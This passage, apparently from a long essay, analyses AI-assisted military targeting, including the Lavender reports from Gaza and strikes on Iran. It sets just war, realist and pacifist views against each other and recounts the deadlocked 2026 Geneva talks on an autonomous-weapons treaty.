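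About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its results without examining the data behind them. At its peak Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could not detect civilian men whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

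At B.'s pace, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 37,000 hours if each name were examined for an hour. A human formally made the decision when Lavender was used, but an officer could not exercise much judgement in the time it takes to recognise that a voice is a man's.

The number of people marked depended on where officers set the threshold. B. said that on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower scores. B. also said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The software also flagged militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

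A separate program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, which the air force usually bombed at night. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed for each junior militant. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says The New York Times later confirmed the figure of 20.

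### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to *The Guardian*. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify every target, that commanders weigh civilian harm for each strike, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

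The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, in which the Israeli officer heading Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that he was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The army may have used a different system after October 2023.

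The two accounts of human review are easier to reconcile, because officers under pressure may skip a careful check that a directive requires. B. described superiors shouting for more targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The military's critics can't prove their case either. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems, although it says the evidence points to a concern with speed more than accuracy. The 90 per cent figure, the 20 seconds and the 37,000 names therefore rest on the word of officers Abraham did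 not name. Several gave matching accounts, and some were defending what they had done.

### A thousand targets in a day

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the clearest recent case of AI targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that uses Palantir software. After a month the total was 13,000. According to Responsible Statecraft, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, credited AI-assisted systems for the pace.

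These figures measure speed but not the error rate, the time officers spent on each target, or the share of targets that were people. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is not the time spent approving each one, since many officers work at once and planners may have prepared targets before the war. In an eight-hour shift, 63 officers could review 1,000 targets for half an hour each, so the pace alone does not support Responsible Statecraft's argument that humans cannot verify enough targets for a thousand strikes a day. This does not show that American officers did anything like this, and O'Connor cites former officials who think that the people using the systems may be unable to keep up.

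Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, was one of the first day's targets. Software may help an army find someone like him, but whether he was liable to be killed depends on what he had done and which side's cause was just. Revisionists and governments would have to settle those questions by argument.

American forces also struck a girls' school in Minab that day. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). In July members of Congress were still demanding the findings of the Pentagon's own investigation (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Neither account establishes that AI chose the school, so the attack is little evidence about AI targeting in particular.

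An earlier campaign provides more direct evidence about civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines the American military's early use of AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The rise alone does not show that AI was the cause, because the number of strikes or the rules for them might also have changed. But the record does not support the promise that such software spares civilians.

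### Why accurate software flags so many civilians

When software rates a whole population, even a low error rate for civilians can mean that it wrongly flags a great many of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000,000 adults live in a territory and 30,000 of them are fighters. A system identifies 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else.

- It flags 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters.
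- It also flags 19,400 of the other 970,000 adults.
- Of the 46,400 people flagged, about 58 per cent are fighters.

This system classifies nearly 98 per cent of adults correctly, yet more than two in five of the people it flags are not fighters. When fighters make up a small proportion of the population (a low base rate), even a small error rate among civilians produces a number of wrong flags comparable to the number of correct ones. For nine in ten flagged people to be fighters, with 27,000 fighters still identified, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.3 per cent of civilians.

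Officers could also raise the threshold. The table compares the original setting with two others, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 60% of fighters, wrongly flags 0.2% of others | 18,000 | 1,940 | 90% |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 27,000 | 19,400 | 58% |
| Low: catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 28,500 | 48,500 | 37% |

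People added by lowering the threshold are much less likely to be fighters than the average for the whole list suggests. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 1,500 fighters and 29,100 other people, so 95 per cent of those added are not fighters. An army that lowers its threshold on slow days, as B. described, is choosing its extra targets from this group.

The 90 per cent accuracy reported for Lavender already accounts for the base rate, because staff checked people whom the system had selected. If that rate held for all 37,000 people selected, about 3,700 of them had no affiliation with Hamas. Sampling error matters little, since a sample of 300 would put the true figure within about three and a half points of 90 per cent. The greater risk is that officers later used a lower threshold than the one staff had tested.

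Accuracy about the target also leaves out the other people in the building. One officer, A., gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 100 such homes, everyone inside dies, and the software is right about 90 of the targets. Then 90 of the 1,100 dead, or 8 per cent, are militants. Perfect software would raise the share only to 9 per cent. People made the decisions that mattered most, which were to attack men at home and to accept so many other deaths.

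Abraham later reported on an Israeli intelligence database implying that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians, as his editor Ben Reiff recalls in the podcast. That figure covers the whole war, including the ground fighting, so it does not measure Lavender's errors.

### Membership and liability

Suppose the software never makes a mistake about who belongs to an armed group. That would be valuable to a lawyer because, as the IDF's statement explains, the law treats a member of an organised armed group as a lawful target. A defender of Walzer could accept much the same test.

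For a revisionist, membership leaves most of the question unanswered. An attacker would have to know several other things:

- Whether the threat is unjust. This depends on what the war is for and what each side is doing in it, and no amount of data about one man's phone will settle it.
- What the person contributes. Surveillance might help here. The officer who lectured in Tel Aviv said that his system had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, and such a commander adds far more to the danger than a clerk does.
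- How responsible the person is. A conscript whose family faces punishment if he deserts may have the same pattern of calls and movements as an enthusiastic volunteer.
- Whether killing the person would reduce the threat. That is a prediction about the war, and it may be false of a junior fighter whom the group can replace in a week.

A classifier that identified members of armed groups perfectly would still flag some people who are not liable to be killed, or whose responsibility is too slight for killing them to be proportionate. It would also miss people who are liable but belong to no armed group, such as the company executives in McMahan's Guatemalan example. Like Wood's weapon that recognises armed soldiers, it would work as well for an aggressor as for a defender.

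Training a system to detect liability would require examples of people already labelled as liable or not liable, and nobody has such a set. The officers who made one would first have to answer the moral questions for thousands of people, and the software would then copy their answers. They would probably assume that their own side was in the right, which is the judgement McMahan thinks people most often get wrong.

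Even membership depends partly on definition. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it in various ways is an operative, and whether someone who left the group still counts. B. remarked that the police and civil defence workers whom Lavender picked out didn't really endanger soldiers. His test, whether someone endangers soldiers, was closer to McMahan's than the software's was.

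### Don't soldiers face the same uncertainty?

A defender of these systems can reply that soldiers don't know who is liable either. A rifleman who shoots at a distant figure in uniform knows nothing about the man's reasons for being there. If not knowing who is liable rules out the software, it also rules out the rifle, and the revisionist faces Lazar's dilemma again. B. also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is Arkin's argument for robots.

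The reply is right that uncertainty alone can't be the objection, because people have to act on probabilities. The question is how probable it must be that the target is liable. Let *p* be the probability that the target is liable, *b* the good done by killing someone who is liable, and *h* the harm of killing someone who is not. On a simple calculation of expected harm, the attack is worthwhile only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, that is, only if *p* is greater than *h*/(*h* + *b*).

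Parkin's threshold is twenty lives saved for each innocent person killed. If killing one fighter saves one life, *h* is 20 times *b*, and the attacker must be more than 95 per cent sure that the target is a fighter. Only 58 per cent of the flagged group in the example above are fighters. Treating that group as a target list would make sense only if killing a non-fighter were less than 1.4 times as bad as letting a fighter go.

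Under the formula, if killing a low-ranking man would save only a tenth of a life on average, the required certainty rises to 99.5 per cent. But the officers in Abraham's report checked junior targets less carefully than senior ones. One of them argued that it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander, but not a junior militant. That is a sensible way to ration staff, but it means the attacks where a mistake is hardest to justify get the least scrutiny.

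The duty to check one's reasons before killing, which McMahan stresses, is stricter for someone who has time. A soldier under fire may have a second to decide, and waiting could get someone killed, so he can act on poor evidence without being reckless. He also has some evidence of the threat, because the other man is shooting at him. An officer with a list of names usually has hours or days, and the man on the list is at home with his family. If the officer spends only twenty seconds checking a name, he has usually chosen to.

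Software can also spread a single error more widely than individual soldiers can. If a hundred soldiers misjudge people independently, their mistakes vary, and each soldier's mistakes affect only the people that soldier meets. If engineers include civil defence workers among the training examples of militants, the software may repeat that mistake across a whole territory.

None of this shows that Lavender was worse than a human analyst at judging individual cases. Abraham's report gives no error rate for the older process, in which officers cross-checked the evidence against each person. But that process could handle only a few dozen senior targets, while the software made tens of thousands possible. If analysts wrongly identified 10 per cent of 50 targets, they would make five errors. The same error rate across 37,000 targets would produce 3,700. A fair comparison should therefore also consider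 that, without the software, the army might not have attacked most of these people.

Revisionists might still find a use for AI in taking people off target lists. Software could search for evidence that someone on a list has left the group, is under age, or has given his phone to his brother, and officers could then remove him. A mistaken removal would usually spare a fighter, which by Parkin's ratio is much less bad than killing a civilian. This would not establish who is liable, but it would rule out some people who clearly aren't.

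A contingent pacifist would say the same evidence confirms that better information does not stop war from killing innocent people on a large scale, and would add that the software made more attacks possible. A realist would set liability aside and ask what the attacks achieved. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, raises this issue about Iran, where he thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

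## What does realism imply for military AI?

A realist would ask whether a weapon brings victory closer, the question Feldstein asked about the strikes on Iran. Realists disagree about why this is the right question. Some only describe states as acting on interest, and others advise states to do so, but the classical realists of the mid-twentieth century, such as the American political scientist Hans Morgenthau and the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, thought that leaders had a moral duty to attend to consequences.

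### Prediction, advice and duty

Descriptive realism is a claim about how states behave. Its classic text is Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, in which Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. Thucydides traces war to fear, honour and interest. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) uses these motives to examine the prediction that drones will turn war into unemotional calculation.

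This kind of realism describes how states behave, not how they should, so a campaigner for a ban could accept it and conclude that the campaign must change what governments see as their interests. It predicts that states will adopt autonomous weapons that work and will readily give up weapons they don't need. The deadlock in Geneva in November 2026 fits that prediction, but it is weak evidence, because if the powers had signed, a realist could have said that signing was in their interest.

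Prescriptive realism also advises states on how to act. According to Law & Liberty, realists think that a state puts itself at a severe disadvantage by applying morality to international politics. The size of the disadvantage depends on the rule. A rule against shooting prisoners barely hinders an army and encourages enemies to surrender, so prescriptive realists can support it. They have no objection to a machine killing someone, as long as the killing serves the state.

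Walzer's book treats realism as the view that war, like a flood or an earthquake, is terrible but neither just nor unjust. *In Defense of Realism* (1997) defends realism against this description, which is especially inaccurate for the classical realists. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Morgenthau calls prudence, the weighing of the consequences of different actions, the supreme virtue in politics. E-International Relations' *A Moral Vindication of Morgenthau's Classical Realism* (2015) concludes that his realism is a moral theory and does not favour war.

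The Quincy Institute's *The Ethics of Realism* finds the clearest statement of this outlook in Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. Weber contrasts an ethic of conviction, which might suit a sincere pacifist in private life, with an ethic of responsibility, which requires officials to consider the wider results of what they do. Officials should put their own country first, but Morgenthau and Niebuhr thought they should also consider international peace. On this view, a leader should risk war by challenging another state's vital interests only if the challenge is essential and has a reasonable chance of success.

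Those two conditions resemble the just war principles of just cause and reasonable prospects of success. But a just war theorist thinks that a leader who meets all the conditions has done nothing wrong, while Niebuhr believed that no one could act in history without guilt. Providence (2020) recounts that he thought the American pacifists of the Second World War wrongly believed they could avoid guilt, and were unwittingly helping Nazi Germany. When they claimed that slavery was better than war, he answered, "I beg leave to doubt it".

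Under an ethic of responsibility, leaders are accountable for the accidents a weapon can foreseeably cause, as well as for the attacks they order. This ethic is therefore stricter about military AI than self-interest alone, but it does not rule out a weapon merely because a machine does the killing.

### The security dilemma

Realists expect arms races even between states that would rather avoid them. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard explanation. No world government can enforce agreements, so each state has to protect itself, and much of what a state does to become safer makes others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. For example, a state that builds a navy to protect its trade can also use it to blockade its neighbours.

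Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey complained that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet held German colonies and trade hostage.

Good intentions do not solve the security dilemma, because a government that is content today cannot bind its successors. Jervis thinks the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking. By that test, rivals should worry little about an automatic gun that protects a warship from missiles, or about Wood's proposed weapon, which would attack only vehicles that had crossed the border. But a rival cannot see the code that keeps such a weapon on its own side of the border, and engineers could change that code quickly.

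### One weapon, two games

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build an autonomous weapon or abstain, without knowing what the other will do. The tables give invented payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's payoff first in each cell.

If the weapon gives a large advantage to a state that has it alone, the states face a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
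| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't build and 2 instead of 1 if B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither built.

If every state would rather nobody had the weapon than be its only owner, the states face an assurance game, which Jervis calls the stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

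| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A should copy B, so its choice depends on how far it trusts B to abstain. Let *q* be the probability that B abstains. Abstaining gives A an expected payoff of 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*, while building gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Abstaining is therefore better when *q* is above one half.

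The threshold depends on how much each outcome matters. Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and changing one number in the table shows why. If abstaining while B builds would be catastrophic for A, worth −5 instead of 1, A should abstain only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure that B will too. A large country that could survive a rival's temporary lead can be less sure of its rival and still abstain.

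The same weapon can belong in either table, depending on how dangerous it is to own. Suppose that once either state builds it, the risk of accidental war lowers both states' expected payoffs by *c*. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint still brings 3, but building alone now brings 4 − *c*. If *c* is less than 1, building is still best. If *c* is more than 1, the game becomes an assurance game, and abstaining is better whenever the rival abstains with probability above 1/*c*. That threshold is again one half when *c* is 2, and it falls to a quarter when *c* is 4.

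Governments may not notice whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It never considered that neither might build. The two games differ in whether joint restraint is better than being the only builder, so they can't be told apart without considering that outcome. Anyone who defends autonomous weapons by saying that the enemy will otherwise get them first also leaves out the possibility that neither side builds them.

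People can also disagree about the payoffs. Advocates of a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union got ahead, while opponents thought the United States would still be safe.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Real governments make repeated choices, talk to each other between them, and can build a little or a lot. The tables can still show which facts would make restraint sensible, but they can't predict what any government will do.

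### The case against a ban

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu and the roboticist Christopher Korpela make a largely realist case against a ban. They argue that states can regulate a weapon only when they share a political interest in doing so, and that today's rivals don't. Countries investing heavily in autonomy are unlikely to sign a treaty, and it would not bind them if they stayed out. The states that did sign would lose a technology that could be decisive when speed and accuracy matter. This is the outcome in the tables where one state abstains and its rival builds.

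Some people who want moral rules for these weapons also expect the major powers to reject a ban. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls it obvious from the start that they would never accept one. "Never" is too strong, because governments can change their minds about what a weapon is worth, as they did about poison gas.

A treaty also has to let each side check that the other is complying. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) holds that cooperation depends partly on whether states can tell a rival's restraint from cheating. This is unusually hard with autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone needs an operator's permission to fire may depend entirely on its software. A state could show inspectors software that requires permission, then replace it when war broke out.

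Inspection need not be perfect, however. Jervis points out that a prisoner's dilemma changes if the players expect to keep playing, because cheats can then lose future cooperation. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma above once a year, with a 90 per cent chance each year that the rivalry will last into the next. A state that keeps the treaty gets 3 a year for an average of ten years, or 30 in all. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, and 2 a year after that because both then build. A state gains by cheating only if the yearly chance of discovery is below one in nine.

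If the rivalry has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting another year, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises to two in three. The calculation also assumes that the cheated state survives to retaliate. Nasu and Korpela warn that the weapons could be decisive, and future retaliation will not deter a state that expects to win outright. For a weapon that gives only a moderate edge, the difficulty of inspecting software is a weaker objection than it first seems.

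Nasu and Korpela also say that a new treaty is unnecessary because the law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably. A realist can't rely heavily on this argument. If states will obey the existing law when it is inconvenient, they might obey a ban too, and if they won't, the existing law offers little protection.

### The case for limits

Realists also have reasons to want limits on autonomous weapons, since commanders can't plan around a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict. The World Economic Forum (2018) published an argument that international law already rules out machines that make their own lethal decisions, but that the tactical objection is even stronger, because "common sense alone precludes allowing automated execution of unpredictable outcomes".

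The danger is greatest when two such weapons meet. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell (2023) warns that their speed and unpredictability could start a conflict or make one "spiral rapidly out of control". She blames much of the unpredictability on software that keeps learning after launch. Engineers could prevent the software from changing after launch, but an exchange between two such systems could still surprise both governments, since neither knows the rules that the other's software follows.

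For example, suppose that each side programs its drones to answer any attack with one 50 per cent larger, and one drone fires by mistake. If each reply takes ten seconds, the tenth comes in less than two minutes and uses about 58 drones. Officers who took half an hour over each reply would need five hours to reach that point, which might be long enough for someone to telephone the other side. If each reply were only 80 per cent as large as the attack before it, the exchange would die away. Speed is dangerous here because it leaves people too little time to notice that the replies are growing.

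The initial mistake need not be likely either. If a thousand systems face the enemy every day and each has a one-in-a-million chance each day of firing in error, the chance of at least one error in a year is about 31 per cent.

O'Connell is not a realist, but realists have good reason to share this fear. For them, war is worth fighting only when it serves a purpose the government has chosen. A war that begins because two programs reacted to each other serves no such purpose, even if every attack is aimed at soldiers.

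Realists also worry about who will have the weapons in ten years. According to *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, a new technology may give a state an advantage over others until they copy or counter it. In the meantime, it may upset the balance of power enough to make war more likely, and a state that believes its rival is about to gain such an advantage may act out of fear.

Cheap drones are also easier to copy than stealth bombers. O'Connell notes that police forces and private citizens already own drones, which could carry almost any munition. *Ghost in the Machine* mentions billion-dollar deals with Iran to build thousands of unmanned weapons, an example of military technology spreading from a middling power. A country that already has superior aircraft and tanks may therefore lose more from the spread of autonomous weapons than it gains by having them first.

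These arguments support narrower measures than a ban. Two rivals could keep autonomous weapons away from a disputed border, since checking the weapons' location by satellite is easier than checking their code. Alternatively, they could require an officer's approval before any system there returns fire. They could also agree not to export the weapons. States without them might see this as a way for stronger states to stay ahead, and a realist would expect them to reject it.

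### Did realism cause the deadlock?

O'Connell blames realism for part of the problem. She describes two outlooks on security. In the first, security depends on having the latest weapons, and governments should reinterpret any rule that gets in the way. In the second, it depends on respect for legal principles that rest on morality and that no government can reinterpret. She says that twentieth-century realism shaped the first outlook and helps to explain why China, Russia and the United States had joined in opposing a ban by 2023. The 2026 papal encyclical on AI likewise attacks "false realism".

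She also answers the claim that a ban would be pointless because states would break it. People made the same argument about bombing undefended cities when the aeroplane was new. A state that deploys the weapons despite a ban breaks the law, and the newness of the technology is no defence.

A realist can reply that states did not need a theory to start arms races. Britain and Germany were building battleships decades before Morgenthau wrote, and the Seistan memorandum shows an army officer reasoning towards an arms race in 1903. Realism may describe such behaviour without causing it. But a theory that officials learn at university may make the behaviour seem inevitable, and O'Connell's argument requires only that weaker claim.

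Realists can also say that she treats the varieties of realism as one. Realism implies opposing a ban only if the weapons serve the state's interests. A prudent leader who expected accidental wars and wide proliferation could support a treaty for the reasons Morgenthau gave for prudence.

O'Connell and the realists disagree more deeply about how much a state suffers for breaking the law. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any penalty for building greater than 1 makes abstaining the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty could be trade sanctions, lost allies or public disgrace, and realists can count avoiding any of these as an interest. O'Connell is right that a treaty can matter without a world police force, because it can attach such penalties to building. Whether they would be large enough to restrain a great power is a factual question, which the principle that the law is binding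 doesn't settle.

### Violence without a blessing

In *Peace without perfection*, the political theorist Jeremy Moses (2017) argues that realism and pacifism are not opposites, despite Niebuhr's quarrel with the pacifists. Moses accepts the classical realists' view that human beings are prone to conflict and that political violence is always possible. But he finds that realists and pacifists are both suspicious of just war theory, because both can see the attempt to make fighting moral as illogical and dangerous.

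The suspicion is easy to understand, because a government that believes it is punishing evil has a reason to keep fighting when its losses get too high, whereas one that believes it is merely pursuing an interest can stop. The belief that it is punishing evil also gives its citizens a reason to forgive what it does. Pacifists object to the killing this permits, and realists object to the waste.

In *A Niebuhrian pacifism for an imperfect world*, Moses traces how Niebuhr gave up his early opposition to war and came to accept a pragmatic version of just war thinking. Moses instead draws on Niebuhr's distrust of perfectionism to recommend a pacifism that accepts that violence may always occur but refuses to give it moral approval.

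This argument can be extended to AI targeting. When a program gives a man a score and an officer compares the expected civilian deaths with a limit, the result resembles a finding that the killing is proportionate. But people choose the score threshold and the limit on deaths, as they did with Lavender. The software makes their decision look rigorous, even though they made it for other reasons. Arkin's "ethical governor" could have the same effect, especially because of its name.

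Writers outside Moses's tradition have made related complaints. Tech Policy Press' *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* argues that a language model can serve a war without firing a weapon, by making "unspeakable violence feel reasonable" to the public and to the generals who plan it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) holds that AI speeds up a long trend, from artillery to precision weapons, of distancing soldiers from the harm they do, but does not change the moral structure of war. It opposes prohibition but warns that leaders may use AI to escape blame for a war.

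Under Moses's approach, officers would describe such an attack plainly. They would say they killed a man and the ten people in his building because they expected some advantage from it, and they would not call the deaths proportionate. A realist could then ask what the advantage was, and a pacifist could ask whether anything could justify the deaths.

A defender of just war theory would point out that this plainness has a drawback, because critics can also use the language of proportionality to hold governments to account. If an army promises to keep civilian deaths in proportion, lawyers and journalists can show when it breaks that promise. It is harder to criticize an army in this way if it promises only to pursue its advantage. Whether moral language has mostly restrained armies or mostly excused them is a historical question, and the answer probably differs from war to war. Moses can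 still keep a role for the law, since someone who refuses to call a killing right can still call it illegal.

A treaty raises a further difficulty for pacifists, because law usually relies on force. In *Anarchy, pacifism and realism* (2018), Moses starts from the anarchist argument that a consistent pacifist must reject every sovereign legal order, since governments need violence to establish and enforce one. He then looks for a path to non-violent international law. International society has no sovereign, which realists usually give as the reason treaties fail. For a pacifist this is an advantage, because no army would enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. States would have to keep the ban because they preferred a world without the weapons and had enough trust that their rivals would keep it too, as in the assurance game.

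## When do rival states agree to ban a weapon?

Realists expect a state to give up a weapon only when that serves its interests, while many campaigners hope that moral revulsion will be enough. Past treaties allow a rough test of these views, because the major military powers have joined only some of the bans on weapons that horrified people.

### Four precedents

The ban on chemical weapons comes closest to complete success, but revulsion alone did not produce it. A declaration adopted at The Hague in 1899 forbade shells meant to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Britain and France replied with gas. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but let states stockpile it, and several powers reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Armies in Europe barely used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Revulsion can't explain Germany's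 restraint, since the Nazi government was murdering people with gas in its camps. Fear of retaliation is a likelier reason, and masks and protective suits had also made gas less useful against soldiers.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also banned possession and let inspectors check factories and stockpiles. The United States, the last state with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards, so inspections did not prevent every breach.

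States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. The United States had been developing portable lasers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The ICRC and several governments argued that it was cruel to blind soldiers for life. Armies could give up these lasers with little military loss, because bullets would stop the same soldiers and the protocol let armies keep their laser rangefinders. The protocol has no inspection system, yet the leading military powers have all joined.

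Anti-personnel mines keep killing civilians for decades after a war. When the parties to the same convention failed to agree on a complete ban in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere. They finished a treaty in 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority outvote objectors, and more than 160 states eventually joined. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving. The danger of invasion had grown, though their citizens presumably found mines no less horrifying than before.

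In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and no government has dismantled a warhead because of it.

| Weapon | Military value | Verification | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Limited against troops with masks and suits | Inspectors check factories and stockpiles | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |
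| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low, since other weapons do the same job | None | No leading military power |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Moderate, but high for a country that fears invasion | Mostly states' own reports | The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and others |
| Nuclear weapons (2017) | Very high, as a deterrent | No agreed way to confirm that a nuclear power has disarmed | All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies |

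People found all four weapons horrifying, so revulsion can't explain why the major powers joined two of the bans and refused the others. Military value explains the difference better. Verification seems to matter less when a weapon has little military use, as with lasers, and more when a rival's cheating would endanger a state.

The United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons for decades, so they evidently thought them worth having. This evidence is independent of the later ban, so using it avoids the circularity of judging a weapon's value only by whether states gave it up. The two states agreed to destroy their chemical weapons as the Cold War ended and inspection became possible. By then a government that used gas also risked sanctions and disgrace, so even a self-interested government had reason to take revulsion into account. Four cases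 are too few to show how much revulsion contributed, but the best explanation of the chemical ban includes both revulsion and self-interest.

Autonomous weapons that target people most resemble mines, because they can endanger civilians, armies find them useful, and a country facing invasion may want them badly. A ban on them would be harder to verify than a ban on mines, because a drone may be autonomous only because of its software.

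### Before the conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can defeat a widely supported text. Governments do not decide independently, but if 128 states did, and each had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time. Consensus did produce the ban on blinding lasers, but the convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003.

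In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on an AI weapons treaty in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the proposal did not list any specific prohibitions. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, instead suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

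On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution referred only to "an instrument", which need not be binding, so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote for a ban.

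Counts of the states that wanted binding rules were lower. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in September that 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, though Jurist describes these as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Some of the increase may come from including states that were only open to negotiating.

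### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On the opening day, Russia objected to the agenda in a dispute over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. It blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates met informally and without the observers. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

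Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the plan failed. Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters and bases some of the account on what delegates said about closed meetings.

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the plan in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".
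- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During Friday night, supporters of a treaty accepted one weaker version after another. One described a mixture of binding and voluntary rules that states would presume to be a protocol, and the next dropped that presumption.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
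- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Negotiators agreed to have the convention's expert group draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so any one of them can still block a treaty then.

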